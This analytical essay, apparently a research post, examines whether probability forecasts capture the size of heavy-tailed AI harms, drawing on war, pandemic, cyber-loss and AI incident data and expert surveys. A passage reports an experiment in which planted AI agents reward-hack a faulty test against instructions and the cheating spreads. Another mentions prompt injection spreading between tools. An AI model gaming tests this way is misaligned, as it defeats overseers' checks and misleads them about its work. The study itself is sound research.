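The probability and the average loss may also be related. In Taleb's lognormal example, more uncertainty made losses less likely to pass the threshold but made the losses beyond it much larger. If the uncertainties above follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, a forecast of P_K reveals nothing about the expected loss only if the correlation between P_K and A on that scale is exactly −1/3. With a stronger negative correlation, a higher probability would indicate a lower expected loss.

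Taleb and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that P_K cannot be a practical proxy for expected loss when losses are heavy-tailed. This claim is much easier to defend, because the three hazards in the previous section had the same P_K but very different expected losses.

Other parts of the exchange have little bearing on whether probability forecasts are useful. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about the results of his strategies for hedging tail risk. Taleb and colleagues replied that one track record proves nothing, and asked why superforecasters aren't rich. They also noted that European regulators have barred retail investors from trading binary options. The ban may be good evidence that such bets are poor investments, but a forecast can be informative even if betting on it is a poor investment.

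### Can anyone estimate the expected loss?

Taleb's argument about averages is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace probabilities with expected losses. If α is below 1, he and his co-authors consider the expected loss unforecastable. Their advice to study the tail index instead is only partly helpful.

Wars show how uncertain an expected toll can be. Clauset estimated a tail index (α) of about 0.53 from the 51 largest wars between states. The usual standard error, α/√n, is about 0.07 here, so two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.38 to 0.68. For a hazard with a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people and a cap of 8 billion deaths, as in the previous section, the expected toll from events above the threshold is about 5,000 deaths at α = 0.68 and about 307,000 at α = 0.38. The two tolls differ by a factor of about 60, even with 51 large events in the data and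 with the 1% and the cap taken as exact.

Cirillo and Taleb accept a similar point in their work on pandemics. They warn that uncertainty about the parameters easily invalidates both point estimates and scenario analyses.

The economist Martin Weitzman took the problem furthest. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should pay to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, the amount has no limit. The reasoning goes as follows:

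- An extra unit is worth more to someone who has less. In Weitzman's model its value is c^(−η), where c is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
- Write c = e^Y, so that Y is the growth in consumption. If Y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a known standard deviation of 0.5, the expected value of the extra unit is e^0.5, or about 1.65 units today (ignoring any discount for time).
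- In reality nobody knows the standard deviation. People have to infer it from limited data, and averaging over the possible values gives Y a power-law tail.
- The probability of a collapse in Y then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The product grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to avoid an infinite answer. Weitzman avoided one by setting a lower limit on consumption, linked to the value people place on staying alive. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is very hard to set. He concluded that cost-benefit analyses of climate change can look far more precise than they are.

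William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very heavy, and society cannot learn about the danger and respond in time.

The condition on risk aversion has strange implications. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level. A one-in-a-trillion chance that consumption falls to a quadrillionth of today's level lowers expected utility from −1 to about −1,001, so a person with these preferences would give up 99.9% of their consumption to avoid it. The infinity comes from differences in utility between consumption levels so low that everyone would already have starved.

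An expected number of deaths can't become infinite in this way, because each death counts the same and the population sets a cap. But Weitzman's worry still partly applies, because when α is well below 1, the expected number depends heavily on the cap, and choosing the cap requires a judgement about accidents that nobody has ever observed.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's paper of that name (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but whatever probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

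If only people alive today count, a tiny chance of extinction adds little to the expected loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance that everyone dies adds 0.008 deaths. Some people also count future generations who would never be born. If 10^16 people could otherwise live, the same chance adds 10,000 lives to the expected loss, and a one-in-a-billion chance adds 10 million. Evidence is unlikely to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, even though the expected loss differs a thousandfold.

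Ignoring every probability below some floor, such as one in 10,000, can mean ignoring a large combined risk. If 10,000 independent hazards each have a probability just under that floor, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that any theory of how to weigh small probabilities has drawbacks. It must either sometimes give up a sure good for a minuscule chance of a vast one, sometimes refuse a vast potential gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

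Yes/no forecasts avoid much of this trouble. Two people who disagree about whether the chance of extinction is one in a billion or one in a trillion can give nearly the same probability for an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. Their answers carry less information about the total loss, but depend much less on guesses about the far tail. This seems to me the best argument for still asking such questions when losses are heavy-tailed.

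### When a yes/no question is enough

In some cases a yes/no question leaves out nothing that matters.

Probability forecasts are still useful when the loss is fixed. If every outcome beyond a threshold does the same harm, multiplying that harm by the probability of crossing the threshold gives the correct expected harm from crossing it. Taleb's examples of binary outcomes are a referendum result and one patient's survival over a set period, though the referendum's economic effects are not binary. Limited liability can have a similar effect. If a company has $10 billion in assets, its shareholders lose everything whether it owes $11 billion in damages or $1 trillion. A yes/no question about whether damages will exceed $10 billion therefore captures the shareholders' losses above that level, but not the victims' losses.

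**There is no worse outcome beyond the threshold.** If the loss is the number of people killed, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so a question about it misses no larger losses. It still leaves out every smaller disaster. For the three hazards in the previous section, extinction accounts for half of the expected deaths at α = 0.5, about 2% at α = 1.1 and almost none at α = 2. Whether the condition holds also depends on what counts as a loss. Someone who thinks permanent oppression or extreme suffering could be worse than extinction will want to ask about those too.

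**The decision depends on one threshold.** Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo point out that the Netherlands builds its dykes to withstand extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record. A family living behind a dyke may only need to know the chance that the next storm will send water over it, because they would leave whether the flood was small or large. The engineers who choose the dyke's height need the probabilities of many water levels and an estimate of the damage at each.

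## Are harms from AI heavy-tailed?

Some kinds of AI harm are probably heavy-tailed and many probably aren't, but nobody has yet measured the tail of AI losses. The strongest evidence is indirect. Wars, pandemics and cyberattacks have heavy tails, and AI could contribute to all three. Records of AI incidents contain mostly small harms and few loss figures. A single AI failure could also multiply in several ways, though experiments have so far measured only parts of this process.

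### Wars, pandemics and cyber losses

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the conflicts in their data that killed more than 25,000 people (331 of 565) and got a tail index (α) of about 0.67. They also redrew the data at random 100,000 times, and fewer than 0.5% of the new samples had an α of 1 or more. Other estimates are similar. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, which correspond to tail indices of 0.5 to 0.7.

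To cap the losses at the world's population, H (7.2 billion when they wrote), Cirillo and Taleb used their smooth method, which replaces each death toll y with

z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest death toll in the analysis. Real wars hardly move on this scale. Their figure for the Second World War, 73 million deaths, becomes 73.4 million. But 7 billion deaths becomes about 26 billion, and z goes to infinity as y approaches H. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling old wars up to the population of 2015, the estimated mean was 36.9 million deaths. The average of the recorded conflicts was 17.7 million. Raising H to 9 billion raised the estimate only to 40.4 million.

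There are much less data on pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb found 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people. Only 25 of them killed more than 200,000, the threshold above which they fitted the tail. They estimated α at about 0.62.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits them as well as a power law does. A power law alone fitted adequately only for the 21 largest, those with more than 350,000 deaths. The estimate of α also kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, which is what a lognormal would produce, when under a true power law it would level off.

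The dispute matters for the theory because a lognormal has a finite mean even without a cap, but it matters less for yes/no questions. With Corral's fitted values and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the average epidemic above 1,000 deaths would kill about 14 million people, nearly three times the recorded average of 4.9 million. About one in five of these epidemics would kill more than 1 million people, and those would cause 99% of the expected deaths. A forecast of whether an epidemic will pass 1,000 deaths would still not distinguish them from the much smaller ones.

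Cyber losses show a similar pattern. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost per data breach. Chen and Wang cite later studies that put the tail index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports a mean loss from malicious data breaches about 47 times the median, but its tail estimates differ widely between categories of incident. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a truncated power law and a lognormal both describe hacking breaches well, so the lognormal is a plausible alternative here too.

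How much of this applies to AI depends on what AI changes. If AI makes pandemics more likely to start but doesn't affect how they unfold, the harm from the additional pandemics will be as heavy-tailed as the harm from past ones. If it mainly helps unskilled criminals commit more small frauds, the tail of past cyber losses is a poor guide to the losses it adds.

### How many observations does a tail index need?

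For a pure power law, the usual standard error of the estimate of α is α/√n, where n is the number of events above the cut-off. Estimating α to within 20% (two standard errors) therefore takes about 100 such events, and to within 10% about 400. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution takes more data because it has a second parameter to estimate.

| Data | Events in the tail | Tail index | Two standard errors either way |
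| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 51 | 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Conflicts of all kinds (Cirillo and Taleb) | 331 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.7 |

The last row includes values above 1, so the epidemic data don't rule out a finite mean even if the tail is a power law. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might change this result, though they prefer to treat the mean as infinite because their other checks suggest it is.

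Only events in the tail count towards n. If only the largest 5% of AI incidents followed a power law, then 100 tail events would require a record of 2,000 incidents, each with its loss measured in deaths or dollars. The events also have to be independent, so a hundred lawsuits over one faulty model are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### Recorded AI incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has almost enough incidents but lacks loss figures. It rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents the tracker held in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only ten scored 5.

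Giudici and colleagues used tools that economists developed to measure inequality. A Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini coefficient summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it. When the tools are applied to losses from incidents instead of people's incomes, a high Gini coefficient would mean that a few incidents caused most of the harm.

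But the tracker rates incidents from 1 to 5, and nobody knows how many times worse a 5 is than a 1. Giudici and colleagues therefore counted the incidents at each rating and measured how unevenly those counts were spread. Environmental harm scored highest, with 0.461 on one of their indices, because nearly every incident had the lowest environmental rating. If every incident had the same rating, that index would be 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity.

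*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied a related measure to incidents from AIAAIC, another public database, and found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated. This result is also based on ranked severity categories, and the paper notes that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently.

Even with exact loss figures, a concentration measure such as the Gini coefficient couldn't establish that losses follow a power law. An exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. A power law with α = 2 has a lower coefficient, 0.33, although its tail is far heavier. This is possible because the Gini coefficient depends on the whole distribution, while α describes only how fast probabilities fall in the tail.

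The closest thing to a fitted severity distribution for AI incidents is one for language models' wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models. Other AI models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated) in half-point steps. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models. A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential, was the best fit for 13, a truncated power law for four, and an ordinary exponential for four.

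Wang acknowledges that a scale with a maximum of 4 can't measure the far tail. The result also depends on how much harm each point represents. If each extra point represented ten times as much harm, an exponential distribution of points would correspond to a power-law distribution of harm.

Two of Wang's other findings bear on yes/no measures. Two models each got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but serious errors made up a larger share of one model's mistakes. Wang also tried to predict the number of serious errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and too low for the other 17.

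*RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found an approximate power law in the number of reports per incident, which is a heavy tail in media attention rather than in harm.

### What incident records leave out

The databases depend on what people report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systemically underreported. It also notes that the AI Incident Database, which supplies MIT's incidents, includes alleged harms and near misses.

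Underreporting can bias estimates of the tail index α in either direction. Suppose the true α is 1 and the chance that a harm reaches the database doubles each time the harm is four times as large. The recorded harms would then have an α of 0.5, making the tail look much heavier than it is. If companies instead hide their worst losses, the recorded tail will be too thin.

No recorded AI incident has killed as many people as a major war or pandemic, but if AI harms are heavy-tailed, that is weak evidence of safety. The same problem arises with wars. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. In simulations where the risk of war never changes, about 62% of histories contain a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The post-war pattern would have to last about another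 century to be good evidence that the risk had fallen.

The AI record is far shorter. If one AI incident in 10,000 started an epidemic of the kind Corral's lognormal describes, and the others killed nobody, the average would be about 1,400 deaths per incident. Yet a record of 1,498 incidents, as many as MIT had, would have an 86% chance of containing no epidemic.

Some evidence suggests that the largest losses are growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew so much faster that incidents per use fell by about 80%. It says that over a similar period the worst cases went from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths, and concludes that losses "could become heavy-tailed". However, Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the evidence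 on severity is a handful of examples. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of losses stays the same.

### How could AI losses multiply?

Taleb and colleagues trace heavy tails to effects that multiply, and regard effects that only add up as fairly harmless. For example, suppose a self-spreading cyberattack starts on one computer and doubles in size every day, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it before each doubling. It then has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching two computers, 1 in 4 of reaching four and 1 in 8 of reaching eight, which is a power law with α = 1.

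If the defenders' daily chance of stopping the attack rises to 75%, α rises to 2, and if it falls to 25%, α falls to about 0.4. How heavy the tail is therefore depends on how fast the attack grows compared with how quickly people stop it, and AI could speed up either. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes a possible AI version, in which a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) spreads through the tools that AI systems share.

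*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear routes to catastrophe from non-linear ones, which involve feedback loops or cascading failures. This distinction only partly matches the one between thin and heavy tails. Chin classifies biological weapons as linear because the attacker causes the harm directly, but an infectious agent would keep multiplying after release.

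Losses can also be large because many customers share one model. Suppose a million customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If their failures are independent, the total will almost always be close to $10 million. If one fault in a shared model causes all the failures, the expected loss is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 99% chance of losing nothing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends insuring independent and shared failures separately, because adding more customers of the same provider doesn't spread the risk of a shared failure.

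In this example, the shared fault makes the rare, large loss account for the whole expected loss, but it doesn't by itself create a power law, since the loss can't exceed $1 billion. The market is concentrated enough for shared faults to matter. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. They compare a failure at one of these companies to the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

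Buying from several suppliers helps only if their products differ. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that several vendors may build on the same underlying model. Separate models may also fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. It isn't yet clear whether this holds in real markets, where traders adapt and rules limit what they can do.

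Bad behaviour can also spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The agents worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Cheating meant writing code just to pass that test, which the agents had been told not to do. In each round, every agent could see the previous code of six neighbours.

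When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents cheated after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

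These experiments measure how far cheating spreads, but the cheating caused no losses, and 12 outbreaks would be too few to estimate a tail even if each had caused a measurable loss. The spread also depends on the model. All the networks used one OpenAI model, whereas in Vaid's smaller tests Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

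### Harms that are probably not heavy-tailed

Many AI harms are small, frequent and close to additive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of recorded incidents involving autonomous vehicles had a severity rating of negligible or minor. Only three reached "substantial", including one in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian. The severity scale is crude, but a thin tail also makes physical sense because a single crash can usually harm only the people in or near the vehicles. Cirillo and Taleb likewise treat deaths from car accidents as thin-tailed.

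A count or a probability works well for harms like these. Suppose a company's chatbot makes 10,000 unrelated mistakes a year, which cost $200 each on average, with a standard deviation of $300. The total will be about $2 million, with a standard deviation of only $30,000. Anyone who can forecast the number of mistakes can forecast the total cost almost as well, and even the worst mistake will hardly affect it.

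This works only while the mistakes are unrelated. In a Dutch welfare scandal that Vei and colleagues describe, a risk prediction system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. No single family's loss was a catastrophe for the country, but one system harmed them all. Crashes of self-driving cars add up one at a time as long as their causes are separate, but a faulty software update could reach every car in a fleet on the same day.

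## What do current AI risk forecasts leave out about the size of harm?

Current forecasts give probabilities at a few widely spaced thresholds, and very few include an estimate of how large a harm would be once it passed one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, for example, one threshold is 50 deaths and another is a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million deaths. The experts' answers to those two questions imply a very heavy tail, with nearly all expected deaths coming from disasters above the second threshold.

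### The main questions and their latest answers

The 62% forecast for an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 comes from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a 50% chance of occurring by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

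The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts how likely an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people is by 2050 under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median forecast was 1%. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median was 5%. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives a 2% forecast from these experts that assumes neither scenario. That post launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. In September 2026, their median for 2050 was 6%, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

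In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than 1 million people in a single year within the next ten years. For AI, six members gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined these using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 10%. A simple average gives 17%, which is the figure to use for expected losses if each of the six is equally likely to be right. The forecasters also weren't sure whether wars fought with AI should count.

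In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Forecasters | Threshold | Period | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | by 2050 | 62% |
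| Metaculus (October 2025) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus (October 2025) | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | before 2032 | 40% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | 100,000 deaths in an epidemic | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Samotsvety | 1 million deaths in one year | ten years from October 2024 | 10% |
| LEAP experts | 10% of humanity | by 2050 | 2% (1% slow, 5% rapid) |

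These rows don't form a single exceedance curve because they come from different people and cover different periods and causes. The Metaculus questions concern AI systems that behave unexpectedly, so an attack ordered by humans wouldn't count, while the epidemic question includes epidemics in which AI plays no part.

### How deadly is an epidemic above 100,000 deaths?

The median expert in the epidemic study gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. (Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.) The risk was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models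 against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Multiplying the death threshold by each forecast probability gives lower limits on expected deaths of 300 a year at baseline, 1,500 and 1,250 in the two AI scenarios, and 400 with the safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 when the Institute later showed them the results of a randomised trial of how language models affect laboratory skills. The revised forecasts again covered the chance of an outbreak but not its size.

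*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does estimate the size of harm, for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. The model multiplies the number of people able to make such a virus by the share who would try, the share who would escape detection and the share of attacks that would become epidemics. The last parameter is the death toll of such an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

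That central figure is 25 times the Institute's threshold. If the epidemics in the Institute's question were that deadly, the 0.3% baseline would mean about 7,500 expected deaths a year instead of 300. The comparison is rough because the Institute's question covers every human-caused epidemic, while Righetti's model covers only small-scale attackers.

Righetti's own baseline is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is the median of his simulations, but comparing expected losses requires the mean, which is higher because the range extends much further above 2,000 than below it. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the mean is about 8,000.

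Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise to 1% and expected deaths to 14,000. Both grow by the same factor, about seven, because he assumes the same death toll per epidemic. But AI could also make epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people even deadlier, which would not change the Institute's forecast.

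### The tail implied by experts' answers

The LEAP experts gave forecasts at two thresholds, which allows a crude estimate of how heavy they think the tail is. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 62% × 50 = 31 deaths for the smaller event. For the catastrophe, it gives 1% × 820 million = 8.2 million deaths with slow progress and 5% × 820 million = 41 million with rapid progress. The catastrophe's product is therefore between 260,000 and 1.3 million times as large.

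To estimate the tail index α, first convert each probability into an event rate, the average number of such events by 2050. If events occur independently at a rate λ, the chance that none happens is e^(−λ), so the probability of at least one is p = 1 − e^(−λ). Solving for the rate gives λ = −ln(1 − p):

- 62% becomes 0.97 events
- 1% becomes 0.0101 events
- 5% becomes 0.0513 events

The conversion hardly changes the small probabilities, but it matters for the 62% because two or more such events could happen.

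Under a power law, the index is the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two thresholds:

- slow progress: ln(0.97/0.0101) / ln(820 million/50) = 4.57/16.61 ≈ 0.27
- rapid progress: ln(0.97/0.0513) / ln(820 million/50) = 2.94/16.61 ≈ 0.18

The experts' 2% forecast gives an α of 0.23. All three values are well below Clauset's 0.53 for wars. At these values, events ten times as deadly would be only 1.5 to 1.9 times as rare, compared with 3.4 times for wars. If this power law held up to a cap of 8.2 billion deaths, disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity would account for 95% of the expected deaths with slow progress and 97% with rapid progress.

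These figures describe experts' opinions and don't measure AI harm. The inputs are also poorly matched, because the 62% has no scenario attached, while the 1% and 5% are each conditional on one. The 2% forecast appears to avoid that problem and gives an index between the other two.

Another mismatch is that the 62% is for a single event, whereas the 10% threshold applies to deaths over five years. Several disasters that each killed 3% of humanity could together pass that threshold. If half of the experts' 2% came from such series of disasters, α for single events would be 0.27 instead of 0.23.

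Both inputs are also medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The Institute avoided this problem elsewhere in the survey by calculating each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk. It could do the same for the tail index, which would also show how much experts disagree about the tail.

The index α would still be below 1 even if the catastrophe forecast were far too high. If the right probability were 0.01% instead of 1%, α would be 0.55, about the same as for wars. For any expert who accepts the 62% and reads its threshold as 50 deaths, the implied α is below 1 unless they put the probability of a catastrophe at about one in 17 million or lower.

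The power law is much less secure, because a power law can fit any two points exactly. Experts may instead have two separate dangers in mind, such as ordinary accidents that kill dozens or hundreds and a loss of control that kills billions, with little in between. A forecast at a third threshold would help distinguish between these two explanations. The power law implies a 6% to 15% chance of an event with more than 1 million deaths by 2050. Samotsvety's 10% is within that range, but it is a weak check on the power law because it covers a shorter period and comes from different people.

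### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

A forecast for the death of over 10% of humanity leaves open whether the toll would be 820 million or everyone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had questions at both ends. From June to October of that year, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the medians for AI, where "extinction" means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

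| By | Over 10% die, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Over 10% die, AI experts | Extinction, AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |

Dividing the forecast probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills nearly everyone. This chance is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100 for superforecasters, and 6%, 22% and 25% for the AI experts. Both groups therefore expected later catastrophes to be larger as well as more likely, and a forecast at only one threshold would not have shown the change in size.

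The second threshold also raises the minimum average toll. If 18% of catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill at least 10% of humanity, the average is at least 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 26%. For the AI experts' 2100 forecasts, the minimum is about 33%. The maximum stays close to 100%, because catastrophes short of extinction could still kill almost everyone.

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of 7 on catastrophe and 37 on extinction. Their track records so far don't show which group is more reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

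### Deaths or dollars

Many thresholds combine deaths and money with an "or", which makes the size of harm harder to interpret. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the exchange rate that each threshold implies:

| Threshold | Dollars per death |
| --- | --- |
| LEAP: 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower: 100 deaths or $1 billion | $10 million |
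| AI models' dashboard: 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| MIT's "catastrophic" level: 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |

Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $400 million, so LEAP's $100 billion threshold is about 240 times as demanding as its 50-death threshold. MIT FutureTech's scale has the opposite imbalance, with a threshold of 1 million deaths that is about 80 times as demanding as its $100 billion threshold. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so financial losses alone could make a disaster "catastrophic".

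The probability of passing a "deaths or dollars" threshold is the probability of passing the death threshold plus that of passing the money threshold, minus the probability of passing both. The LEAP experts' 62% could come almost entirely from accidents with at least 50 deaths, or it could include a large share from cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and kill nobody. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the dashboard's thresholds are ambiguous in the same way and that its figures for them "are not forecasts of deaths alone".

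This also affects the implied tail index, α. If the 62% came entirely from events that cost $100 billion, then at Righetti's rate the lower threshold would be equivalent to 12,000 deaths, and α would rise from 0.18–0.27 to 0.26–0.41. For α to reach 1, the lower threshold would have to be equivalent to 8.5 million deaths with slow progress or 43 million with rapid progress, and no plausible exchange rate turns $100 billion into that many deaths.

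The estimate of α from the Metaculus pair is more sensitive to whether events pass the thresholds through deaths or money. From the lower question to the higher one, the death threshold rises tenfold but the money threshold rises 200-fold. The forecasts of 80% and 40% correspond to 1.61 and 0.51 expected events. If the events pass the thresholds through deaths, α is ln(1.61/0.51)/ln 10, or about 0.5. If they pass through money, it is ln(1.61/0.51)/ln 200, or about 0.22. The forecasts fit these two quite different tails equally well.

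### When the probability rises but the expected loss falls

The forecast for the higher Metaculus question rose from 25% when Samotsvety quoted it in 2024 to 40% a year later. The rise may be bad news, but the typical size of the events could also have changed.

Suppose wider use of AI raises the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths from 62% to 80%, while better safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from 2% to 1%. The average number of smaller events rises from 0.97 to 1.61. If each additional event kills 1,000 people, the increase adds about 640 expected deaths, while the safeguards prevent at least 8.2 million. Someone who tracked only the 50-death threshold would see the risk rise by 18 percentage points, even though expected deaths fell by millions.

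The two changes could even have a common cause. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a year with several deadly accidents might make a catastrophe less likely. (It might also be a sign that safeguards are failing everywhere, in which case both probabilities should rise.)

Comparisons between dangers have the same weakness. Samotsvety gave war a 23% chance of killing over 1 million people in a year, more than double its figure for AI. AI would still have the higher expected death toll if, among events that large, AI disasters killed about two and a half times as many people on average as wars.

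The 2022 superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). These probabilities don't settle which danger has the higher expected death toll, because that also depends on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction. If each of those killed exactly 10% of humanity, the expected toll would be about 38 million deaths from nuclear weapons and 46 million from AI. If each killed 20%, it would be about 70 million from nuclear weapons and 60 million from AI.

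For biological weapons, which group of forecasters looks more worried depends on the death threshold. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biorisk experts in the tournament expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. For larger disasters, the experts' estimates were again higher than the superforecasters', at 3% versus 0.8% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and 1% versus 0.01% for extinction.

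## How can forecasters be asked about the size of a harm?

A survey designer can ask forecasters about the size of a harm in at least five ways. The most practical for AI is probably a threshold ladder, which repeats one yes/no question at rising thresholds. But every format requires somebody to make a judgement about the worst outcomes, and for a heavy-tailed harm that judgement can determine most of the expected loss.

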